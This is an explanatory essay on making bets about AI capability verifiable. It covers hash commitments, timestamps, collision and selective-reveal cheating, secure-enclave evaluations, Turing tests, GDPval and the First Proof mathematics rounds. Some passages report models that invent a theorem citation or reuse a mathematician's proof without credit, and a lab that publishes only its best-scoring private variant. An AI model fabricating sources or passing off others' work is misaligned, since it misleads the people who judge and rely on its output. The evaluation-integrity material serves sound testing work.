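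A pseudonymous programmer, George, has built a website that automates the procedure for short predictions. *Sealed Predictions* explains that the site computes the SHA-256 hash of the word "sealed", a random number and the text of the claim, then publishes the text and the number on a date the user chose. The site is convenient for ordinary forecasts but a poor choice for questions meant to test AI, because it sends each claim to OpenAI's content moderation service before sealing it, and George admits to being able to decrypt claims early. Ana should compute the hash for those questions on her own computer.

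### Proving the date

A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since Ana published the hash, so the date of publication matters too. Ben can keep the email in which Ana sent him the hash as his record of the date, but the resolver and the public need a timestamp, because otherwise they would have to trust both bettors about the date.

A timestamping service receives the hash, adds the time and signs both with a secret key. It never sees the questions. Anyone can then check the signature with the service's public key. If somebody learned to forge such signatures, Ana could write new questions in 2028 and attach a timestamp from 2026.

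This risk became more serious in December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to newer public-key cryptography, the kind used for digital signatures. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses behind the warning while testing unreleased models. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), neither the companies nor the NSA named the affected algorithms, but Mozilla understood that they included at least one widely used public-key system.

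Cryptographers disagreed about how much to infer from the warning. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signatures use, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had been recommending the alternatives before the discoveries.

None of these announcements gives a reason to doubt SHA-256, which is not a public-key system. The weak point is the signature on the timestamp. Ana and Ben can avoid depending on one signature by recording the hash in several places that neither controls, such as a newspaper advertisement, a few public web archives and the Bitcoin blockchain. To backdate the hash, Ana would have to tamper with all of them. If they also want a signed timestamp, they should choose a service that uses one of the newer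 algorithms.

### Guessing what is in the file

A hash without a salt doesn't hide a short text. If Ana seals the sentence "Ben will win", Ben can hash that sentence and a few hundred similar ones and see which matches. George quotes a LessWrong user who posted the bare hash of a secret prediction in January 2011. If the prediction was short, any reader who guessed the wording could have confirmed it immediately.

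Longer texts can also be guessable if they have a predictable form. A key to forty yes/no questions has 2⁴⁰ possible versions, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tries a billion per second can try them all in about 18 minutes. Nobody could guess the exact wording of forty questions about unpublished stories, but Ana may also want to seal an answer key or her own forecast of the score.

The salt solves this problem because a guesser has to get both the salt and the text right. Thirty-two random characters from a set of sixteen give 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. The salt has to stay secret until the reveal, unlike the salts that websites store next to hashed passwords. A website's salts stop a thief from using one precomputed list of hashes against every account, but a thief who can read them can still guess the password for a particular account.

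Ana also needs to keep the salt safe, because without it she can't prove that the questions match the hash. The terms should cover what happens if she loses the file or refuses to release it. Otherwise she could see from the model's answers that she is about to lose, and falsely claim to have lost the file. A reasonable rule is that she forfeits the bet if she can't produce a matching file. It would be fairer if the author also deposited a copy with the resolver.

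### Twelve presidents with one fingerprint

In November 2007, three cryptographers announced that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They posted a hash of the prediction and promised to release the document after the vote. They kept the prediction secret to avoid influencing the public debate, according to *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* (2007), a press release from CWI, the Dutch institute where one of them worked.

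Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) prepared twelve documents that had the same hash but named different winners of the 2008 US presidential election. *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* explains the trick and lists ten of the names, including Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. They kept the other two back as a puzzle for readers. Their prediction was certain to look good, because after the election they could have released the document with the right name and discarded the rest.

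Stevens and colleagues had deliberately used MD5, an old hash function for which other researchers had found collisions in 2004. MD5 reads a file in blocks and updates an internal state after each one. If two different files produce the same state and are identical from there on, they end with the same hash. Stevens's team hid a block of calculated data inside an invisible image in each PDF, and chose the data so that pairs of files reached the same state. They then merged the pairs until all twelve files shared one state. Each merge reduced the number of different states by one, so the twelve files took eleven merges. A merge took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC.

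Even a suspicious reader with only one of the PDFs would have found nothing wrong, because it was a valid document that named one candidate and contained no trace of the other eleven. Ana could do the same with an easy and a hard set of questions, wait to see how good the models of 2028 are, and release whichever set suits her.

The attack works only if the cheat builds all the files together before publishing the hash. Stevens and colleagues could not have made a new document to fit a hash that someone else had already published. So a weak hash function is mainly a danger when the person who seals the file has an interest in the result. If a neutral author had prepared and hashed the questions, Ana would find it much harder to swap them, even with MD5.

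The remedy is to use SHA-256, for which nobody has published a collision. The 2011 prediction on LessWrong used SHA-1, which Stevens and colleagues expected to fail eventually, and researchers produced a SHA-1 collision in 2017. AI is now speeding up work in cryptography, so I think a second hash from an unrelated function, such as SHA3-256, is worth publishing for a bet that runs for several years. A cheat would then need two files that have the same hash under both functions, and the extra hash takes Ana only a few seconds.

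### Sealing every possible answer

Someone can also cheat without breaking the hash function. Ten yes/no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A cheater can write one file for each set, seal them all under different names or in obscure places, and later reveal only the file that turned out to be right. That file will pass every step of the check, and the audience will see ten correct predictions with an early timestamp.

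A cheat who accepts a slightly worse record needs far fewer files. Two files, one with every answer "yes" and one with every answer "no", guarantee at least five right out of ten. An error-correcting code, a way of spacing out strings of bits, gives 128 files that guarantee at least nine. A program could seal all 128 in under a second.

The same method works with questions. Ana could seal fifty different question papers and, when the models of 2028 arrive, reveal the one on which they score lowest. Ana and Ben can prevent this by making a single public commitment. The signed terms should contain the hash, labelled "commitment 1 of 1", and state that no other file counts. If they need to correct a question later, both sign a second numbered commitment, and the first stays on the record. George's site has a related safeguard. Users can't delete their claims, so their failures stay visible,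 though this helps less against someone with several accounts.

AI companies can be selective in a similar way. According to research cited by Trask and colleagues, one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by public votes, and then published the top scorer. Sealed questions don't prevent this, so Ana and Ben still need their rules on models and attempts.

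### Releasing questions one at a time

With a single hash of the whole file, Ana has to release all the questions or none. She and Ben may want to release only some, for example to save extra questions for a rematch or to show the resolver one disputed question without exposing the others.

A hash tree makes this possible. Suppose there are four questions. Ana gives each question its own salt and hashes the two together, which gives *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄. She then hashes these in pairs and hashes the results:

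*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂),  *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄),  root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

Ana publishes only the root. To release question 3, she gives Ben the question, its salt, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. Ben computes *h*₃ from the question and salt, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines that with *h*₁₂ to get the root. If the result matches the published root, question 3 was in the tree from the start, and Ben has learned nothing about the other three questions. With eighty questions, Ana would supply at most seven extra hashes per question. Each question needs its own salt, because releasing question 3 reveals *h*₄, and with a shared salt Ben could test guesses about question 4 against it.

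The tree also fixes each question's position, so Ana can't include two versions of question 12 and choose between them later. But she can still choose which questions to release, and she would naturally prefer those the model gets wrong. She and Ben can prevent this by using a public random draw to pick the questions.

For example, Ana seals eighty questions, and the terms name a national lottery draw to be held a week later. After the draw, anyone can hash the winning numbers together with each question number from 1 to 80. The forty questions with the lowest hashes go into the test. Ana can't predict the lottery, and Ben can repeat the calculation. Ana has to seal the tree before the draw. If she already knew the winning numbers, she could put her favourite questions in the positions that the draw would select.

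Suppose Ana has slipped ten unfair questions into the eighty. On average the draw will select five of them, and the chance that it selects all ten is about 1 in 2,000. She can't concentrate the unfair questions in the test, but they will still make up about an eighth of it, as they do in the pool. The draw protects against selective choice, but the bettors need some other protection against a bad pool.

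### Hashing the answers instead

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed instead publishing the questions and sealing the answers with hashes. He was worried about tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. An ordinary benchmark on that subject would list questions with their correct answers, which would be useful to a terrorist. The organisers of First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, similarly published their problems and kept the answers encrypted at first.

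To make a hashmark, several experts write questions and answers, and each sends an auditor the questions along with hashes of the answers. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer them and send back hashes. The auditor keeps a question if enough experts answered it and their hashes match. This lets the auditor check that the experts agree without learning their answers. The auditor then publishes the questions and the hashed answers. To test a model, a developer hashes its answers in the same way and counts the matches.

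Everyone has to be able to compute the same hash, so the salt can't be secret. Bricman uses the question itself as the salt. This stops an attacker from reusing one list of hashed guesses on many questions, but anyone can still guess the answer to a single question. He limits guessing with a deliberately slow hash function, set to allow about one attempt per minute on one core of an ordinary processor.

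Bricman is open about the weaknesses of the scheme, and several of them would be fatal for Ana and Ben:

- **Exact wording.** Two answers that differ by one letter have completely different hashes. A question can ask for the standard name of a chemical, but not for an explanation of why a character lied to her sister.
- **Guessable answers.** An attacker can settle a yes/no question in two attempts, which the slow hash stretches to about two minutes.
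- **Help from a model.** A model that rarely gets the answer on its first try may still have it among its hundred most likely guesses. At one guess per minute, checking them all takes less than two hours.
- **False reports.** A developer runs the test privately and can claim a perfect score or hide a good one.

Publishing the questions also leaves much of the contamination problem unsolved. A company that can't copy the answers into its training data can still pay experts to work them out. In a bet, Ana would care more about hiding the questions than the answers. Bricman considered hiding the questions too, but saw no easy way to do it, because a developer needs to give the questions to the model.

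His scheme would suit a narrower bet, for example on whether a model can identify forty obscure compounds from their properties. Ana and Ben could run the test together, which would remove the problem of false reports. They would still have to agree on one exact way of writing each answer.

### Unfair questions and leaks

Ben can use the hash to verify that Ana didn't change the questions, but he can't use it to tell whether they were any good or who has seen them. The sealed file could contain forty trick questions, or questions about details that the stories never mention. Ana could also have shown the file to a friend among the twenty graduates, and the hash would still match.

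Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private while making its design public. Their model is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose publisher keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Ana and Ben could do this on a small scale by publishing the marking rules, the range of topics and five sample questions that won't appear in the test. Ben could then object to the style of question before he signs. It also matters who writes the sealed questions, because publishing the design won't protect Ben if they are nothing like the samples.

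The questions also stop being secret when somebody types them into a company's model. As Truong and colleagues note, every request to a commercial model has to include the full question, which the company can store. It can therefore keep an exact copy of all forty questions, whereas a person who sits an exam may remember only a few. Companies sometimes promise not to keep records, and Trask and colleagues say that such contracts have long kept outside tests confidential. But the tester still has to trust the company, and even an honest company could accidentally train a later model on the questions.

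How much this matters depends on when the leak happens. If the model answers all forty questions once, on the last day of the bet, the company has no chance to train that model on them first. But if Ben runs the real questions through each new model in 2027 to see how his bet is going, a model released in 2028 might have trained on them. He should use separate practice questions for that, and for working out the best prompts. If Ana and Ben plan a rematch, they should treat every question they have used as public.

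They could also avoid the problem by testing a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can be downloaded. Ana could then run it on an offline computer. But their bet covers any model on public sale, and the developers of the strongest models generally don't release the weights.

### Hiding the questions from the model's owner

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which the company could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the old arrangement as a choice between two risks, with either the tester handing over the questions or the company handing over the model. The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

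The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and similar dangers. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the tests. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the model's responses either.

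Enclaves also rely heavily on hashes. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the enclave's chip. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes all the software it has loaded and signs the hash with this key. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, both sides first agree to the test, and one of them starts the enclave. Each side then requests the signed hash and checks that the enclave is running the software they expect. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to make their programs work together. They upload the real versions encrypted and review each other's code. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve, and then releases the result.

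The code is the difficult part because Google doesn't want to show testers exactly how its model runs, but hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. Under the proposed solution, each side can black out parts of its code, and software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini relied on some of Google's private functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, but here the cloud provider also owned the model.

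Even so, the pilot protected the questions much better than an ordinary request to Gemini would have. It made an accidental leak into training data very unlikely, and deliberate theft would have taken planning and carried a serious risk of exposure. The pilot is weaker evidence that a tester could keep questions from a determined developer. Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues that the security firm found in an enclave system for processing users' messages with AI. Eight were severe and could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections.

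The technology has moved quickly since 2024, when Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried an earlier version. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes that trial, which used GPT-2, an openly available model then five years old, instead of one of Anthropic's own, and tested it on five questions from a public dataset. Neither the model nor the questions were secret, so the trial could show only that the technology worked.

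Ana and Ben are unlikely to get an enclave for a $1,000 bet. An enclave adds less than 5% to the computing, but Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort. The largest models would also need many linked machines, which the pilot didn't include. A public institute might run the test for a bigger wager. The enclave could then hash the question file as it loads and include the hash with the result, so that both bettors could confirm the model had answered the sealed questions.

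In Google's pilot, "double-blind" meant that neither side could see the other's property. The name could mislead people who know the term from medicine, where it usually means that neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them know who got the real treatment. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them knowing that a model had written them, with no human answers for comparison. This was fine for a safety test, but Ana and Ben's bet needs judges who don't know who wrote each answer. An enclave or hash can't ensure that, so somebody has to remove the names and shuffle the answers before the judges see them.

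## Tests that set model answers beside human answers

Once somebody has removed the names and shuffled the answers, Ana and Ben still have to decide what to ask the judges. They could show a judge two explanations of a character's motives and ask which one a machine wrote, which one is better, or whether either is right. A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Judges might spot its answer at once because it is tidier than a graduate's, and prefer it for the same reason. They might also prefer a fluent answer that gets the plot wrong.

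| Question | What the judge does | Result if the model exactly matches the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Can you tell them apart? | Guesses which of two answers came from the machine | The judge is right half the time |
| Which do you prefer? | Picks the better answer or calls a tie | The model wins as often as it loses |
| Is it correct? | Checks each answer against a standard | The model passes as often as people do, if anyone has measured how often that is |

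### Two hours with each candidate

The oldest of the big public bets on AI dates from 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 at stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and with a computer, and the computer passes if they can't reliably pick it out. Turing didn't specify how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be, so Kapor and Kurzweil had to set both in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

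A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their delegates, take two of the seats and together choose the third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone who holds a middle position. If either bettor is unavailable when the 27-year bet is judged, the foundation fills his seat with someone who shares the views he set out in a 2002 essay.

The committee picks three judges and three human foils, whom the computer has to resemble. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews all three foils and the computer by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. The foils and the computer all try to seem human and may invent life stories. The foils can't get help from machine intelligence. In 2002 that rule may have suggested neural implants, but it now also bars foils from asking a chatbot what to say.

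The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The second condition is harder to meet. If all three judges mistake the same foil for the machine and rank the computer just above that foil, the computer has fooled every judge. But its median rank of 2 beats only one foil, so Kurzweil loses. Judges could only rank a perfect imitator at random, so even that would sometimes fail, though it would pass at least half the time because tied medians count in its favour.

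The computer's chance of winning depends partly on the number of attempts, which the rules leave open. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer must pass. A computer with a 60% chance in each trial would pass at least one of three about 94% of the time and all three about 22% of the time. The committee can set the required number and should do so before the trials begin. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, but the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one.

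The bet has three years left to run, and forecasters on Metaculus favour Kurzweil. In October 2025 they gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass in time, on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

### Picking out the real Dennett

Judges can also try to tell a model's answers from those of one particular person. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser and their collaborator Matthew Crosby tried this in 2022 with the cooperation of Daniel Dennett, a well-known philosopher of mind. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on most of Dennett's writings, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. People saw Dennett's answer among four of the model's and had to pick it out. Schwitzgebel (2022) reports how they did in *Results*.

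The team tried not to reveal which answer was Dennett's or to favor the model. They cut each of GPT-3's answers to roughly the length of Dennett's and made all the quotation marks and dashes uniform. They used the first four answers that were long enough and didn't contain the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett", regardless of quality. These rules excluded about a third of the model's answers.

| Judges | Number | Average score | Score from pure guessing |
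|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
| Paid online participants with degrees | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |

Schwitzgebel and Strasser had expected the experts to get at least eight of the ten questions right. None got all ten, and only one got nine. On the hardest question, whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, 11 experts chose the same GPT-3 answer and five chose Dennett's.

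The experts' score of 51% was well above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. Suppose an expert recognises Dennett's answer with probability *k* and otherwise guesses among all five. Then *k* + (1 − *k*)/5 = 0.51, which gives *k* ≈ 0.39. The same expert would score about 69% if each question had only one rival answer. So the experts could often tell which answer was Dennett's, and a bettor who read "about half" as "indistinguishable" would be wrong. A bet like this needs to specify the number of alternatives as well as the pass mark.

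The experts also rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how much it sounded like Dennett. Dennett averaged 3.5 and GPT-3 averaged 2.3. The experts picked the wrong author half the time, so this clear gap suggests that the ratings contain information that the guesses don't. Neither the ratings nor the guesses measured the quality of the philosophy.

Some of the difficulty came from Dennett, whose answer about robots ended with the advice to "have a baby". One reader of the blog took this for a computer glitch, and another found it delightfully clever. Dennett later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to the answer. Other readers relied on clues that had little to do with philosophy, and one noticed that the real Dennett used first names for people he knew.

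Schwitzgebel insisted that this was not a Turing test, because the experts couldn't ask follow-up questions. He was sure that a longer exchange would have exposed GPT-3. GPT-3 is now many generations old, so the study is mostly of historical interest as a measurement of AI, but its design would suit Ana and Ben's short written answers better than two-hour interviews would.

### Five minutes of conversation

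Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run the best-known modern Turing tests. In their first two experiments, a judge talked to one partner, either a person or a program, and decided which it was. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they switched to Turing's original arrangement, in which the judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and decides which is the person. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention.

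| Experiment | Best model | How often judges took it for a person | How often they took people for people | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First online game, published 2024 | GPT-4 | 50% | 66% | 22% |
| Second experiment, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 22% |
| Two partners at once, 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 73% | 27% | 23% |

Jones and Bergen called their second paper *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* because judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, which is close to what guessing would produce. But judges in the same experiment took real people for people 67% of the time, so a partner they called human was somewhat more likely to be one. In a bet on whether GPT-4 was indistinguishable from a person, one side could have cited the 54% and the other the 13-point gap. The gap seems to me the better measure, because the rate for real people shows how suspicious the judges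 were.

The 2025 design removes this ambiguity. Exactly one partner in each conversation is human, so the two rates add up to 100% and a perfect imitator scores 50%. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 56%, which is statistically hard to tell from 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, far enough from 50% to show that the judges could distinguish it from people, but they usually picked it as the human. It was better than the humans at seeming human, at least in a five-minute chat with a student or a paid online participant.

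The prompt accounted for much of this success. Jones and Bergen had told the model to act as a slightly introverted young person who was fond of internet slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 scored 36%. In a bet on a Turing test, prompting is therefore likely to matter as much as the choice of model.

If GPT-4.5 had an independent 73% chance of fooling each of Kurzweil's three judges, it would fool at least two of them about 82% of the time, but that would satisfy only the easier of the two conditions. His judges also get two hours with each candidate, while Jones and Bergen's had five minutes, and the committee can choose judges who know how language models fail. The 2025 result is good evidence that judges can no longer tell people from machines in a short casual conversation, but much weaker evidence about a long interview by an expert.

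### Which piece of work would a professional rather have?

People who employ a translator or an accountant usually care about the quality of the work and rarely about whether it seems human. OpenAI designed its GDPval test, released in September 2025, to measure quality. It covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on real work, 30 for each occupation. Each task includes the files needed to do it and requires a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

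For each task, a professional and a model each produce the finished work. Another expert from the same occupation compares the two versions without knowing which is which, and judges which is better or whether they are equally good. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and reported its main results on those.

When the test launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, against 38.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had designed the test and paid for the grading, so it is reassuring that a competitor's model came first.

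The scores then rose quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons. The model won just under 50% outright, tied about 21% and lost about 29%. Counting each tie as half a win, as Ana and Ben's draft does, gives about 60%. A bet that the model would "beat professionals more than half the time" would have narrowly lost if only outright wins counted, and comfortably won if ties counted as either half wins or full wins. The headline figure, which combines wins and ties, rose to 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and about 85% for GPT-5.5 in April.

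These results are strong evidence that models can do well-specified office tasks to a professional standard. They are weaker evidence about whole jobs, where clients change their minds and employees ask them what they meant, because in these tests the model gets full instructions at the start and hands in one piece of work.

Each comparison also depends on the taste of the expert who grades it and the effort of the expert who wrote the human answer. When OpenAI had two experts grade the same pair, they agreed only about 71% of the time. Such disagreement doesn't matter much for an average over hundreds of comparisons, but it could easily decide a bet with forty questions. Preferences also don't show how bad the losses are. A brief that loses because of clumsy headings counts the same as one that loses because it misstates the law.

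### Ten questions from mathematicians' drawers

In mathematics the third question usually matters most, because a proof with a gap fails however well it is written. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had solved all ten, with proofs of about five pages or less, but had never posted or presented the solutions. They released the answers in encrypted form with the questions, which fixed the answers in advance much as a hash would, and published the keys about a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

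Before the release, the team tried roughly twenty candidate questions on the best public models to find the models' limits. This carried a small risk of contamination because, although the team had opted out of sharing data for training, they understood that Google would keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for thirty.

In the team's own tests, public models solved two of the ten questions, including the one Tamara Kolda had contributed. Kolda says in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that Google's and OpenAI's models both used a technique that was not in her solution, and neither gave a source. She suspected the method had been published only because the two answers were so alike, and she had to track it down herself.

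Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that the wider effort did better. Outside groups that linked several public models together solved one more question. OpenAI's internal model appeared to get five right and Google's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. Together, AI systems seem to have at least partially solved as many as eight questions.

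In the same week, a bet on "how many of the ten AI can solve" could have come out at two, three, six or eight. Part of the spread reflects real differences between public and private systems. But nobody formally graded the proofs or could check how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged "limited human supervision", which included suggesting that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, while Google said nobody had intervened. Abouzaid and his co-organisers rightly called the round an experiment, not a benchmark.

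### A second batch with referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which had stricter rules and ten new problems with human proofs of up to eight pages. This time the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had to use publicly available models and got 24 hours and a single attempt at the ten problems, with no human help.

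Thirty specialists graded the results at Harvard over two days in June. Two or three of them read each solution and put it in one of four categories borrowed from mathematics journals: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The first two counted as a pass. An error called for minor rather than major revisions if the referee was so confident an expert could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. The editors told referees not to place a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however badly written it was.

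| System | Main model | Problems passed | Computing cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro, with advice from other models | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Itself, with one prompt per problem | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

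On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. ProofCouncil's total is usually given as six, as in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), but Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven", which it attributes to answers close to the line between minor and major revisions. On the sixth problem, a fault in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil with no answer. ChatGPT alone solved that problem flawlessly, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other one, so the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed. A bet on ProofCouncil passing "at least seven" would have depended on a server error, which is a good reason to include a clause about technical failures.

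### Were the referees blind?

The referees didn't know which system had written each proof, because the organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, even the people who ran the systems knew them only by letters. But the editors, who turned the referees' recommendations into final verdicts, could see which system was which. First Proof had also accepted unconditional donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. There is little sign that any of this affected the results, and the editors published their reasoning and the referees' reports so readers can check.

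The referees knew that every proof came from AI. One called a solution the "least like a mathematician" of the set, and another wrote that "the AI incorrectly cites a result". This kind of blinding protects a comparison between ProofCouncil and ChatGPT from bias, but not one between AI and people, because a referee who distrusts machines could mark all four systems down. Even if human work is mixed in, judges may recognise a machine's style.

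Richard Schwartz evidently refereed answers to the second problem, which he had contributed. Three systems solved the problem, about a relative of the Möbius strip, by adapting a paper of his, and two of them didn't cite it. One referee, noting that a solution cited older papers on the subject, wrote that it was "pretty shocking that mine is not". Schwartz passed the solutions anyway, which makes his verdicts more believable.

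### What the human solutions were for

The organisers did not give the referees human proofs to grade. A single expert had checked each human solution some weeks earlier, and some were revised in response. Gilbert, who contributed a problem to the project, describes this check in *First Proof, Second Proof* as a separate review of correctness and style. The human solutions then served as a reference.

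First Proof has no human baseline. The headline on Castelvecchi's article is true in a sense, since people had solved ten problems and the best system solved six. But the result was bound to favour people, because a problem could enter the test only if a person had already solved it and several leading models had tried and failed. The people had also chosen problems in their own specialities and taken as long as they liked. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the work behind the sixth problem, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved for $11.

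A fair comparison would give other mathematicians 24 hours to solve the ten problems without AI, then shuffle their proofs in with the models'. Most would probably do badly outside their own field, but anyone betting on whether AI is better than mathematicians at such problems still needs that measurement.

Reference solutions have limits too, because a problem can have more than one right answer. On the fifth problem, about random processes, ProofCouncil used a new argument to prove a stronger intermediate result than the authors had. The third problem asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and nobody has a complete answer. The authors had proved it for every probability up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set, including ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. All three referees recommended a pass, but an automatic check against the authors' answer would probably have failed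 the proof.

### Correct but unpublishable, readable but wrong

In many cases, the referees judged a proof's quality differently from its correctness. The solutions to the Möbius problem passed, but one of them reused Schwartz's terms and even his labels, partly line by line, without naming him. The organisers thought a journal would probably have rejected it at once if a person had submitted it. On a topology problem, the referees agreed that UCLA's proof was correct but too badly written to publish.

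ChatGPT's attempt at the eighth problem had the opposite fault. The referees found it generally lucid, but it had a vague paragraph and some irrelevant citations in place of the crucial step. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. A reader choosing the better of that proof and an honest partial attempt could easily have picked the proof with the invented theorem.

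Asking judges which answer they prefer, as GDPval does, would be risky in mathematics unless the judges had the time and knowledge to check every line. The organisers wrote that a non-specialist would find it hard to isolate an error in ChatGPT's answer to the fifth problem. The model had cited a result as though it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in that gap. Even the specialists found the solutions hard to check, which Abouzaid told Moskowitz was one of the main findings.

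The contributors had also written down in advance how hard they thought their problems were, a practice bettors could usefully copy. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang gave a sufficiently advanced AI a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction for the eighth problem, and a 40–50% chance of a clear and correct verification. None of the four systems passed. This is only slight evidence that Payne and Wang were too optimistic, because three of the four systems relied on the same OpenAI model and probably failed for related reasons.

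### Nine out of ten by October

The score of six out of ten was beaten in October, when the organisers ran a third batch of ten new problems, with human proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, answered nine correctly, and that Astra on its own answered seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Costs also fell, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra.

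The same announcement describes both scores as two better than in the previous batch. That is right for OpenAI's model, but for ProofCouncil it implies an earlier score of seven, not the six in the published verdicts. The organisers had presumably decided to count the problem spoiled by the server error, or had settled a borderline case differently. Because two official documents from the same organisation support different results for the same test, a bet on "First Proof's score" would be ambiguous unless it named a document.

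*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, the rise from six to nine is hard to explain unless the models improved, especially since the length limit for the human proofs rose.

The new scoring penalized wrong answers. Referees graded correctness from −1 to 1, and a blank answer earned zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a hopeless one −1, answering raises a system's average score only when its proof is more likely than not to be correct. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege, a system from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three right. MerLean, from an academic team, got four right. Humanize, built on the open-weight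 model Kimi K3, answered all ten and got none right.

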